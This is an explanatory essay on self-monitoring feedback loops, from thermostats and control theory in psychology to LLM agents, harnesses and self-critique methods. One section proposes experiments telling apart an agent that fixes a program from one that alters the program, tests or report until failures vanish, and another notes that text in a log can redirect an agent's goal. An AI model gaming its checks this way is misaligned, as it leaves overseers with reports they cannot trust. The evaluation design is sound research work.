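# Self-monitoring feedback loops in autonomous agents and how they fail

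## The negative feedback loop and the theory of self-regulation

In a self-monitoring feedback loop, an agent checks its progress, compares it with its goal, and acts on the difference. Engineers have built such loops into telephone amplifiers and many other devices since the late 1920s. The founders of cybernetics extended the idea to animals in the 1940s, and psychologists have used it since 1960 to explain how people pursue goals. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) now use the same kind of loop. The model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal, and many such agents also review their own work along the way. A self-monitoring loop can swing back and forth around its target, lose the target, or run on a signal that the agent itself has distorted. The theory that explains these failures is much older than LLM agents.

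### Four parts and a disturbance

Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Principles of Feedback Control*, divide the negative feedback loop into four parts, all of which can be found in a home with a thermostat. The reference value is the temperature set on the dial, say 20 °C. The input function, or sensor, is the thermometer, which measures the room temperature. The comparator checks this reading against the dial setting. The output function, or effector, is the furnace, which runs when the reading is too low. The furnace warms the air, and the thermometer measures the warmer air, so the result of the action becomes the next input. The loop is called "negative" because the action reduces the difference between the reading and the reference value.

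The discrepancy, which engineers also call the error signal, is the difference between the reference value and the sensed state. A disturbance is any influence from outside the loop that moves the state, such as a cold night, an open window or a dozen guests. Gain is the size of the correction the loop makes for a discrepancy of a given size. Delay is the time between a change in the state and the correction that responds to it. The radiators, for example, need twenty minutes to warm up, and the room keeps cooling in the meantime.

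Heating a room shows what the loop achieves. Suppose that an unheated room takes the outdoor temperature, and that a heater adds some number of degrees to it. An open-loop heater, which has no sensor, runs at an output set in advance. If it is set to add ten degrees, the room reaches the desired 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside. When the outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C, the heater still adds ten degrees, so the full disturbance reaches the room, which drops to 10 °C.

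A heater connected to a thermometer could add 19 degrees of warming for every degree the room is below 20 °C. (A household thermostat only switches the heater on and off, but graded output makes the arithmetic easier.) On the 10 °C day, the room settles at 19.5 °C, because the half-degree discrepancy makes the heater add 9.5 degrees to the outdoor temperature. At 0 °C outdoors, it settles at 19 °C, because the one-degree discrepancy makes the heater add 19 degrees. A 10-degree drop outdoors therefore lowers the room temperature by half a degree.

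| Heater | Room when it is 10 °C outdoors | Room when it is 0 °C outdoors | Effect of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, fixed output | 20.0 °C | 10.0 °C | 10.0 degrees |
| Closed loop, gain 19 | 19.5 °C | 19.0 °C | 0.5 degrees |
| Closed loop, gain 99 | 19.9 °C | 19.8 °C | 0.1 degrees |

Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive the general rule behind these figures. They write one linear equation for each part of the loop and solve them together. Write *p* for the sensed state, *r* for the reference value, *D* for the disturbance and *G* for the loop gain, which is the product of the amplifications all the way round the loop. If every quantity is measured in the same units, as in the heating example, the loop settles at

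*p* = [*G* / (1 + *G*)] × *r* + [1 / (1 + *G*)] × *D*

With no feedback, *G* is zero and the disturbance alone determines the state. As *G* grows, the first fraction approaches one and the second approaches zero, so the state approaches the reference value regardless of the weather. Once the gain is large, its exact value matters little. In the table, a fivefold increase changes the room temperature by less than one degree. This tolerance made negative feedback valuable from the start. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, realized on a ferry ride to work in August 1927 that negative feedback could make telephone amplifiers almost immune to variations in their vacuum tubes. According to Powers and colleagues, control systems engineering grew from that idea.

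The closed-loop heater has no information about the weather. It responds in the same way to frost, an open window or a failing radiator, because each of them affects the one quantity it senses. The designer of an open-loop heater would have to foresee and measure them all. However, the closed loop acts only after the state has moved. The formula also describes only a loop that has settled, not how it settles. With a long delay and a high gain, a loop can keep correcting a discrepancy that has already gone, so that the state overshoots the reference value, sometimes by more on each pass.

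### From cybernetics to psychology

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field cybernetics and defined it as the science of communication and control. Physiology already had a similar idea in homeostasis, Walter Cannon's term for the processes by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and heart rate within bounds. Wiener's proposal that negative feedback reproduces functions of living organisms met resistance among psychologists. Robertson and Powers's textbook *Introduction to Modern Psychology* (1990), written from a cybernetic perspective, lists the early objections: that an organism made of such loops could only keep itself constant and never change, that the idea might fit physiology but not thought or personality, and that a scientific psychology had to begin with the environment because behaviour was a response to it.

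A feedback loop need not hold behaviour constant, because its reference value can change over time. For example, a traveller whose goal is the whole journey across Europe by car, and not merely the arrival, compares each day's position with the stage of the route planned for that day.

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram brought the feedback loop into the psychology of everyday action with *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* in 1960. Their unit was the test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) sequence. The person tests the present state against the desired one, acts on the world if the two differ, tests again, and leaves the sequence when they match. In their best-known illustration, a person hammering a nail looks at it, strikes if the head sticks up, looks again, and stops when it is flush. A thermostat regulates indefinitely, but most human tasks end, and TOTE adds an explicit exit.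 A person or a program that works through a task needs some test that ends it.

William Powers and two colleagues published a general feedback theory of behaviour, also in 1960, which Powers developed over the following decades into perceptual control theory. Its central claim is that organisms control what they perceive, varying their actions as much as they must to keep the perception where it should be. Robertson and Powers reverse the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that the world acts upon the person. When someone steps outside on a cold day and turns back for a coat, a behaviourist sees the cold changing the person's behaviour, whereas Powers sees the person controlling the air temperature next to the skin.

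Both descriptions fit the coat, so choosing between them requires cases where they differ. Powers and colleagues offer several that anyone can run on a home computer. In one, a participant uses a mouse to move a white dot around the sides of a red rectangle. The program distorts the relation between mouse and dot so that the hand must move in an almost perfect circle to trace the rectangle on the screen. Participants trace the rectangle and believe that their hand is also moving in a rectangle, even after they have seen the record of the circle. They were controlling the path they saw, and their hand made whatever movements that required.

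In another demonstration, three unrelated disturbances make a ball drift sideways, change shape and tilt. The participant secretly picks one of these aspects and holds it steady with a mouse that affects all three equally. Software can almost always identify the chosen aspect because the mouse movements correlate best with the two that the participant is ignoring. This pattern arises because the feedback loop cancels the disturbance to the chosen aspect, so it hardly varies, while the same mouse movements change the other two.

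The heating example can mislead in a similar way. When the outdoor temperature fell by ten degrees, the heater with a gain of 19 raised its output by 9.5. An observer who plotted output against outdoor temperature would find a straight line and might conclude that cold triggers heating by a fixed rule, although the device has no outdoor thermometer. The slope of the line reflects mostly the physics of the room, so an observer can learn very little about the heater from it. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion, and they suspect that it misled generations of psychologists who recorded stimuli and responses.

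A feedback loop controls its sensor's reading, so it can work perfectly by that measure and still hold the world in the wrong state. Suppose sunlight makes the thermometer read three degrees too high. On the 10 °C day, the loop with a gain of 19 now holds the room at 16.65 °C instead of 19.5 °C, a drop of 2.85 degrees. With a gain of 99, the drop is 2.97 degrees. Higher gain suppresses disturbances to the room but also passes on more of the sensor's error, because the loop brings the *reading* to the reference value and has no other information about the room.

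The closest quantitative evidence on how well negative feedback models describe people comes from tracking tasks, in which a participant keeps a cursor on a moving target. In one example from Powers and colleagues, the participant's tracking error over one minute was 10% of the target's range. A simple feedback model fitted to that person reproduced the mouse movements with an error of 3.6%, so it also reproduced part of the person's mistakes. The best fit included a delay of about 133 milliseconds, and fixing the delay at zero raised the model's error to 6%. These results count against an old suspicion among psychologists that feedback is too slow to guide skilled movement, or that any delay would make a sensitive loop highly unstable. They are strong evidence about tracking movements, but psychologists had weaker evidence when they extended the theory to areas such as careers and friendships.

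### Goals as reference values

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier did the most to bring the negative feedback loop into the study of personality and motivation, beginning with a 1981 book and a 1982 article, *Control theory*, which also addressed clinical and health psychology. In *Discrepancy-Reducing Feedback Processes in Behavior* (1998), they trace the approach to Miller, Galanter and Pribram and to Powers, and call themselves "part of a second generation of psychologists who regard it as plausible."

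In Carver and Scheier's theory of self-regulation, the sensor is perception, including a person's perception of their own conduct, the reference value is a goal, standard or intention, and the effector is behaviour. Pursuing a goal means reducing the discrepancy between what the person perceives and the goal. A student who means to write ten pages and sees four on the screen has a discrepancy of six pages, and writes to reduce it. The clinical review *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* explains that behaviour reduces the discrepancy indirectly, by changing the environment and therefore what the person perceives. Carver and Scheier later added another loop, which senses the rate of progress and whose discrepancy a person experiences as good or bad feeling.

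People hold many goals at once, at very different levels of abstraction, and a single loop cannot represent that. Powers's solution was to stack the loops, so that the output of a higher loop becomes the reference value of the loop below. He came to it through a puzzle about reflexes. The knee-jerk reflex is a small control system that resists any change in its muscle, so it was unclear how the brain could ever move the leg. Powers and colleagues propose that the brain changes the reflex's reference signal, which is simpler than switching the reflex off and on again. The reflex then moves the limb to its new setting while still resisting disturbances along the way. Each higher system sets how much of a perception the one below should produce, and only the lowest loops act directly on muscles.

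The following table breaks the goal of being a considerate host into lower and lower levels, ending with hand movements. It omits several of the levels that Powers proposed.

| Level | Reference value | What the loop senses | Output, which sets the reference value below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Be a considerate host | Whether the guest is comfortable | Give the guest a cup of tea |
| Program | The guest has tea the way they like it | How far the preparation has got, and whether they take milk | Fill the cup |
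| Sequence | The cup is nearly full | The level of the tea | Tilt the pot to a certain angle |
| Limb position | The pot is at that angle | The felt and seen position of the hand | A certain tension in the forearm |
| Muscle tension | The forearm is at that tension | Strain in the tendon | Contraction of the muscle |

Lower levels of the table show how the host does something, and higher levels show why. The hierarchy also determines which level a disturbance affects. If the pot is heavier than it looked, the loop for muscle tension compensates within a fraction of a second, and the host may never notice. If the guest has given up caffeine, adjusting muscle tension or the tilt of the pot won't help. The host has to change the program and put the kettle back on for herbal tea, but the principle stays the same. Higher loops run more slowly than lower ones, so the host may need the whole evening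 to find out whether the guest felt welcome.

Applied work uses the same structure. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* attributes a nine-level hierarchy to Carver and Scheier and uses three of its levels for health: improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day, and taking a particular walk. Edwards (1998), in *Cybernetic Theory of Stress, Coping, and Well-Being*, describes a salesperson whose ambitious sales target sets lower-level targets for new accounts and repeat business, which in turn set a number of calls for the day. One call then provides input at several levels, since it counts towards the day's calls and perhaps towards a new account.

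Control at one level implies control at the levels below it but does not guarantee control at the levels above. A host can become so absorbed in perfecting a sauce that the guest sits alone for an hour. Every loop from the recipe down to the wrist movements is working well, and the host notices the discrepancy only when attention returns to the principle of being a good host. Carver and Scheier came to think they had underestimated how often this happens. Well-practised sequences can start without input from higher levels. Someone may pocket a ten-dollar bill found on the pavement before considering any principle about lost property. They connected this with dual-process theories, which distinguish a fast, associative mode of response from a slower, deliberate one, and they assigned programs and principles to the deliberate mode.

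In a discrepancy-enlarging loop, the reference value is something to avoid, which Carver and Scheier call an "anti-goal", and the system acts to get further from it. Alone, such a loop would keep increasing the distance without limit. In living creatures, a discrepancy-reducing loop usually takes over. An animal running from a predator sees a burrow and runs towards it. A host who dreads an awkward silence soon looks for a topic that both people enjoy. An instruction of the form "avoid X" therefore guides action only weakly until it is joined to something to approach.

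### Do people reduce discrepancies or create them?

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who founded social cognitive theory, wrote in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001) that discrepancy reduction by itself "tells only half the story and not necessarily the more interesting half." Bandura (1991) argued that a person in a negative feedback system does nothing once their performance matches the standard. But people who reach a standard commonly set a higher one, especially if they have a strong sense of their own efficacy. They also begin to exert themselves as soon as they adopt a goal, before they could have received any feedback that they were falling short. Motivation therefore requires people first to create a discrepancy, by committing themselves to something beyond their present performance, and then to reduce it.

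Edwin Locke, whose goal-setting theory was the leading account of motivation at work, argued that a thermostat regulates itself only in a metaphorical sense, since humans install its mechanism and it has no goals of its own (Locke, 1991). He added that control theorists had been forced to patch the original model. One of them had included an "amplifier" for sensitivity to error, which that theorist compared to commitment to a goal, and had brought in expectation and memory as "symbolic control loops." Critics asked what the loop itself explained if the theory needed all these borrowed parts to resemble a person.

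The main reply, from Edwards, is that adopting a standard that differs from the present state creates a discrepancy, and in a hierarchy the higher loops do this to the lower ones all the time. A runner who has just managed ten kilometres and now aims for fifteen is reducing a discrepancy in some higher goal, such as finishing a marathon in the autumn. This also answers the complaint that such a system would simply lower its standards, because lowering the day's target closes the gap at one level but leaves the gap above it open. Edwards follows Powers in placing the basic conditions of survival at the top, where lowering the standard would amount to giving up on life. He also answers the charge of borrowing, arguing that the additions leave the negative feedback loop intact as the core mechanism. Goal-setting theory had itself been revised several times since Locke's first version of 1968.

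The cybernetic reply is logically sound, and Bandura had already conceded part of it. He accepted that an executive system could sit on top of a feedback loop and keep raising or lowering its standards. He insisted, however, that such an executive must anticipate how much effort a goal will take, judge its own efficacy, respond to its performance with satisfaction or discontent, and reflect on whether its standards are suitable. The two sides still disagree about whether that executive is another feedback loop or something of a different kind. But if a theorist may posit a higher goal whenever someone raises a target, raised targets can never count against the cybernetic theory. The reply can be tested only if someone identifies the higher reference value independently. Powers's school does this by gently disturbing the variable that the person is supposed to be controlling and checking whether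 the person's actions cancel the disturbance. This test is easy to run when the person is controlling a cursor, but hard to run when the goal is an ambition.

Bandura relied on experiments he ran with Daniel Cervone in the 1980s. They gave some participants a goal, some feedback about their performance, some both and some neither. Goals with feedback raised effort substantially, while either one alone had no lasting effect. Bandura read this as support for his own theory, but it fits the loop just as well, because a comparator can't detect a discrepancy without both a goal and feedback. He also found that effort grew with the number of self-influences at work in a person, such as confidence, discontent with a poor performance, and a challenging standard of one's own. This is harder to derive from the loop alone. An advocate of control theory would have to treat confidence and discontent as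 parts of other loops.

Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen tested the disagreement directly in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* (1996). Their participants worked through several trials with four intellectual tasks and set their own goals for how many problems to do on each. If people only reduced discrepancies, these goals should have converged on their past performance, but many participants kept setting goals above it, even after long experience with the tasks. This is clear evidence against a theory with a single loop, but it proves little against a hierarchy of loops, because a higher goal may have set the raised targets. The study examined need for achievement, which could supply such a goal. Edwards, reviewing the field two years later, wrote that too few studies had compared the rival predictions to tell yet how useful cybernetic theories were relative to the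 alternatives.

The debate then turned to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own capability. Bandura held that this belief drives performance. Jeffrey Vancouver, an organisational psychologist working with control theory, expected that it could also lower performance, because people who think they are nearly at their goal sense a smaller discrepancy and make less effort. He and his colleagues had participants play repeated games of Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on each guess. Players with higher average self-efficacy tended to perform better on average, with a correlation of 0.54, but within the same player from game to game the relation was negative. Vancouver's explanation is that confident players wrongly judged that they had thought the clues through, and his team's later study counted the logical errors that result from insufficient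 thought. When the experimenters assigned a harder goal, performance improved, as both theories predict.

Bandura and Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses and the large literature on goal setting to show that confidence and personal goals improve performance, and argued that this evidence contradicted the Mastermind results. Bandura later drew up a table of 20 alleged methodological deficiencies in Vancouver's studies, including that Mastermind is a guessing game. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver answered each one, classing 15 as false or mostly false and five as true but trivial. He has the stronger argument about the guessing game, since players differed consistently in ability, which would not happen if the game were pure luck. He also pointed out that researchers who only observe and compare people cannot tell whether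 confidence improves performance or results from it.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Able people can be more confident and perform better, even though each of them prepares less when feeling more confident. A meta-analysis dominated by comparisons between people would show the link between confidence and better performance but miss the drop in preparation. In the feedback loop, overconfidence distorts sensing, as sunlight on a thermometer does. The sensed state is closer to the reference value than the true state is, so effort stops too soon. Vancouver (2005), in *The depth of history and explanation as benefit and bane for psychological control theories*, attributed much of the dispute to a poor understanding of the history of control theories and of the different levels at which the same behaviour can be explained. On that reading, Bandura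 describes what people do when they aspire, and control theorists propose mechanisms that could produce that behaviour. Neither side has shown that a hierarchy of feedback loops actually produces human ambition.

Any theory this broad also invites a more general suspicion. *Re SMTM*, an essay on feedback accounts of the brain, compares their advocates to people with a hammer to whom everything looks like a nail. It notes that the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, and its author feels no need for a grand theory of the body that unites the two.

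Carver later defended a more modest position than such critics fear. He still thought in cybernetic terms, but he sometimes deliberately wrote about "goals" instead because he worried that the word "cybernetic" put readers off and led them to overlook the strengths of the approach. He and his colleagues recommended feedback control as a heuristic, arguing that the principles governing bodily movement probably have something in common with those governing higher mental functions. They granted that in many contexts "approach" and "avoidance" describe the behaviour well enough without the full apparatus.

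Carver and Scheier, in *Goals and Behavior* (1998), treated "reference value" and "goal" as interchangeable for most practical purposes, but the regulation of blood sugar involves a reference value without a goal. The body senses departures from that value and corrects them, yet nobody pursues a blood-sugar level in the way that a host pursues a guest's comfort. Locke's complaint about the thermostat therefore still applies in a narrower form, because finding a sensor, a comparator and an effector in a system shows how it corrects itself but not whether it has a goal of its own.

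## Which part of an LLM agent does what in the loop

The language model in an LLM agent only reads and writes text, which it processes as tokens (words or fragments of words). Its context window is the limited amount of text it can read at once. During a run, the window holds the user's request, the actions so far and their results, and the model has no other record of what has happened.

The harness is the software around the model that carries out its actions, returns the results and controls what enters the model's context. If the model writes a command to run some tests, the harness runs it and copies the output into the context. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness also checks the model's outputs and determines when the agent retries, asks for help or stops.

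### A coding task, step by step

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges one night too few for stays that include 29 February, and the hotel asks an agent to fix this without breaking anything else. The program has 40 tests, each of which checks one result.

| Step | What happens | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness puts the hotel's request into the context | Reference value: correct bills in leap years, and everything else still working |
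| 2 | The model asks for a test run, and the harness returns "38 passed, 2 failed" | Sensor: the test program and the harness that relays its output |
| 3 | The model reads the failures against the request and writes that the program always gives February 28 days | Comparator: the model. The discrepancy is its written diagnosis |
| 4 | The model writes a new version of the date function, and the harness saves it | Effector: model and harness together |
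| 5 | A second run returns "39 passed, 1 failed" | Sensor: the result of the action becomes the next input |
| 6 | The model repairs the remaining fault, sees 40 passes and reports that it has finished | Exit, as in the test-operate-test-exit sequence |

The parts of the loop do not correspond one-to-one with the parts of the software. Sensing, for example, depends on the test program, the harness and the model's reading of the output. If the harness keeps only the last 20 lines of a long output, a failure reported earlier never reaches the comparator.

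Like a thermostat, the agent can correct disturbances without knowing their cause. If a colleague changes the price list during the run and a test of the totals fails, the agent can work on that failure as it would on its own mistake. The request is also the top goal in a hierarchy like the one for making tea. It determines a lower goal, the correct length of February, which determines the wording of a single line. An agent can get that line right and the hotel's bills can still be wrong, for instance if the invoice template has another fault.

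### Loops built from self-critique

The hotel's tests come from outside the model. Two methods published in March 2023 popularised loops that rely on the model's own criticism. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs: it writes a draft, writes feedback on the draft, and rewrites the draft in the light of the feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat until the feedback signals a stop or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their experiments. If *M* is the model, *x* the task, *y* a draft and *f* the feedback on it, with subscripts counting the rounds, then

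*y*₀ = *M*(*x*)

*f*ₜ = *M*(*x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

The prompts differ from line to line, but *M* is always the same model, so it serves as sensor, comparator and effector.

The method did well on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. Evaluators preferred the refined versions of GPT-4's dialogue replies to the first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the poor result to the feedback, since ChatGPT's comment on 94% of the problems was "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points, so the models could fix some errors they had failed to detect.

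Feedback also has to identify what is wrong. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. Unlike a thermostat's discrepancy, which is only a number of degrees, the specific feedback indicated what to change and how.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that carries lessons from one attempt to the next. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before trying again.

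The evaluator differed from task to task. For general-knowledge questions, it compared answers with an answer key. In text-based household tasks, a rule flagged an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action and getting the same response. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and the computer ran them.

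On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the programming loop raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests the agent writes for itself. Of the solutions that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. When the tests are too lenient to catch an error, the agent submits the wrong solution and stops.

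They also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Without tests, the loop solved only 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written lesson, it solved 60%, the same as the model alone. Eight points is only four problems, so the figures are suggestive at best, but they fit the theory that the loop needs both a working sensor and a correction that uses the sensor's information.

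### Three maps of the same loop

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant (the room in the heating example) and the part that acts on it the controller or regulator. Three papers from May 2026 apply these terms to language models, and each gives the model a different role in the loop.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the context as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the results of actions as the feedback. At each step, the model picks an action based on the context, and the action and its result update the context. For code generation, however, they treat the codebase as the plant (the system being controlled) and reuse the symbol for the context to represent the state of the code.

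*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) treats the model as the plant, the part of the loop being controlled. The system revises a single answer to a reasoning problem. A detector looks for errors in the answer, a controller writes a correction prompt for that type of error, and the model generates a new answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe the harness as the controller and the model as an "open-loop" policy, a rule that turns whatever text it receives into an action. The model receives only the part of the run's state that the harness selects, so they assign memory and error recovery to the harness.

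| Source | Plant | Controller | Sensed signal | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, general account | The context | The model | Results of actions | The task specification, held in the context |
| Wang and colleagues, code generation | The codebase | The model | Test results | The original specification |
| Wu and colleagues | The model as it generates an answer | The component that writes correction prompts | Type, severity and location of a detected error | An error-free answer, which is only implicit |
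| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's run, including the model's actions | The harness | Results that the harness has filtered and checked | States consistent with the goal |

The mappings differ because the researchers want to explain different things. Wu and colleagues follow one answer through a few revisions, and the model produces that answer. Wang and colleagues follow a long run in which the model selects every action. Zhang and colleagues want to know why the same model gets different benchmark scores in different software. The mathematics of feedback does not determine where the controller ends and its environment begins, and an agent has no natural boundary like an animal's skin.

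How developers assign roles in the loop to parts of the agent affects where they look for a repair and what they can expect a better model to fix. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which a model receives a failed test result and repeats its earlier plan. Under their mapping, this is a fault in the regulator, but they propose to treat it through the harness, which would reject any edit that lacked a diagnosis of the failure. Zhang and colleagues predict that a more capable model will cause fewer errors but won't improve the response to those that occur. They also address the objection that capable models will eventually manage their own context and recovery, arguing that developers have so far redesigned harness components as models improved rather than removing them.

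The study tested three models with three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks. The simplest harness had no retries or checks, while the fullest had self-checks at every step, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness clearly matters, but the relative sizes of these effects depend on the choice of models, which had similar scores on a public leaderboard, and of harnesses, which were designed to differ. A large effect also doesn't show which part is the controller, because improving a sensor can improve the whole loop, as a better thermometer would in a heating system.

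Their account does supply a useful measure, control lag, which is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed tool call, and the corrective signal reaching the model. They propose it for future evaluations but did not measure it in their own experiment. Control lag covers only part of the delay in the loop. If an agent breaks a function at step 5, the harness first detects the failure at step 15, and the model receives the report at step 16, then the control lag is one step but the total delay is at least eleven.

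For the hotel's program, the codebase is the natural choice of plant because it is what the hotel wants changed. The model and harness then form the controller together. The model does most of the comparing, but a harness that doesn't let a run end while any test fails does some of it too.

### How far the analogy holds

In the heating example, gain was a number because warming and discrepancy were both measured in degrees. An agent's discrepancy is a piece of text, which has no scale in common with the agent's corrections. Counting failed tests doesn't provide one, since one missing line can make all 40 tests fail, while a single failure may require a new design. The formula for a loop's settled state therefore can't predict how close an agent will get to its goal.

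Wu and colleagues try to measure severity with a score between 0 and 1. It combines disagreement among five fresh answers (weight 0.4), the model's doubt about its least certain step (0.35) and a failed check of the logic between steps (0.25). In their example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and the model gives the total discount as 35% instead of 32%. Three of the five fresh answers agree, so disagreement is 0.4. The model rates its confidence in the doubtful step at 35 out of 100, so doubt is 0.65. The logic check fails, which counts as 1. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.64, which is above the 0.3 threshold for a correction.

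Now suppose all five answers are 35%, the model's confidence is never below 95, and the logic check passes. The score falls to about 0.02 and the system makes no correction, though the answer is as wrong as before. The score measures the model's uncertainty, which is a guide to the true discrepancy only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

The reference value is also less secure than in a thermostat, where the room's temperature cannot change the setting. In the classical control law that Wang and colleagues start from, the correction is proportional to *r* − *y*, with the reference *r* separate from the measurement *y*. In their equation for the agent, the action depends only on the context, which contains both. A sentence in a log file can therefore change the agent's goal as well as its information about the current state.

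Finally, one model may fill every role, as in Self-Refine, so the same misconception that causes a wrong step can also lead the model to approve it. Tests written by the model reduce this risk because the results come from running the code, but the model still chooses what the tests check.

Some parts of the theory still apply despite these differences. Researchers can still count delays in steps and observe whether an agent returns to its goal after a disturbance. If a particular agent demonstrably resists disturbances to some quantity, the analogy is more than a metaphor in its case.

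### Finding out what an agent controls

The test for the controlled variable, which Powers and colleagues use on people, can show this. The researcher disturbs a quantity and checks whether it moves. A controlled quantity should hardly move, so an effect on the disturbed quantity counts against the hypothesis that the system controls it, whereas in most experiments a predicted effect supports the hypothesis.

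Their example is a study of beavers. If beavers build dams partly to silence running water, they should act against the sound even when no water is escaping. Researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the speaker. This suggests that the sound is one of the things beavers control.

A coding agent might likewise control whether the program passes its tests, or only the report that it passes. The two normally change together, so an experimenter can't tell which one the agent controls just by watching it succeed. The experimenter needs to introduce disturbances that change one without changing the other.

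| Disturbance | Agent that controls whether the program passes | Agent that controls the report |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks, but the report still shows 40 passes | Finds the fault another way, for example by running the program, and repairs it | Carries on |
| The program works, but the report shows a failure | Checks the program, leaves it alone and looks for a fault in the reporting | Changes the program, the tests or the report until the failure disappears |

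The experiment is fair only if the agent has a source of information besides the report, because an agent that sees only the report cannot respond to a fault missing from it, whatever its goal. The agent must also be able to alter the tests or the report. Otherwise the experiment cannot show whether it would prefer to do so.

A single suitable response is weak evidence of control, because training may have taught the model a fixed reaction, such as editing code whenever the word "failed" appears. The experimenter can check this by introducing faults that require different repairs. A control system will vary its actions to reach the same end state, while a fixed reaction will succeed only when it happens to suit the fault. Each condition also needs many repetitions because a model's output varies from run to run.

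### Whether a detected discrepancy drives the change

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revise their answers. Five models and a group of non-expert human annotators answered the same questions, then reconsidered their answers without new information. On four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, average human accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also started at 83% but fell to 81.5%, and none of the other models gained more than half a percentage point. On a task that involved rating film reviews from 1 to 10, reconsidering lowered the humans' average error but raised every model's.

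On the mathematical questions, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Simply answering again would produce the same pattern, although Tao and colleagues take it as evidence that the models detect their errors. For example, a model might be 95% reliable on 80 easy questions and 50% reliable on 20 hard ones, where each question has one tempting wrong answer. If it ignores its first answers and starts afresh, it will change about 63% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, a ratio of about six without any error detection. This happens because its errors are concentrated on questions where its answers vary. Accuracy stays the same, since about nine answers change in each direction. The example supports Tao and colleagues' main conclusion, that a model's revision on such questions is hard to distinguish from generating a new answer.

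They then supplied the missing sensor by telling the models whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. A model that rejected its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would correct a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o about a third, and Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large only about 17%. Even perfect detection therefore left most errors uncorrected. The signal was more useful for protecting right answers, and the models kept at least 97% of those.

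Part of the effect on film ratings came from the prompt, which invited the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When a neutral prompt asked for changes only where the model could identify a specific error, revisions became much rarer and the losses shrank, though they did not disappear. The five main models are now old, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in a supplementary experiment. The lack of outside information, to which Tao and colleagues attribute the failure, cannot be the whole explanation, because the human participants had none either and still improved.

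McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, came closer to Powers's test by disturbing models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to the activations that pushed the output towards a concept unrelated to the question. They added the pattern at every token, so the disturbance continued throughout the answer. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

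They call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of steered responses, and it restarted and improved in 3.8% of all steered responses. Four smaller models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses. By Powers's standard, the larger model controls the topic of its answer only weakly, because it did not openly resist most disturbances. But the measure misses any recovery without an explicit restart, and the researchers deliberately set the steering strong enough to spoil the average first attempt.

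To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into new runs without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched comparison under steering. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered ones did. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without a separate monitor of the activations. Continued steering mainly makes the correction less likely to succeed.

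After a restart, the model still has to stay on topic while the steering continues. Relevant text already in the context helps, because a model tends to continue on the same topic. Across 447 episodes, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding passage, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own restarts. Relevant context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Selection may also contribute, because the study counts a restart as resistance only if it improved the answer.

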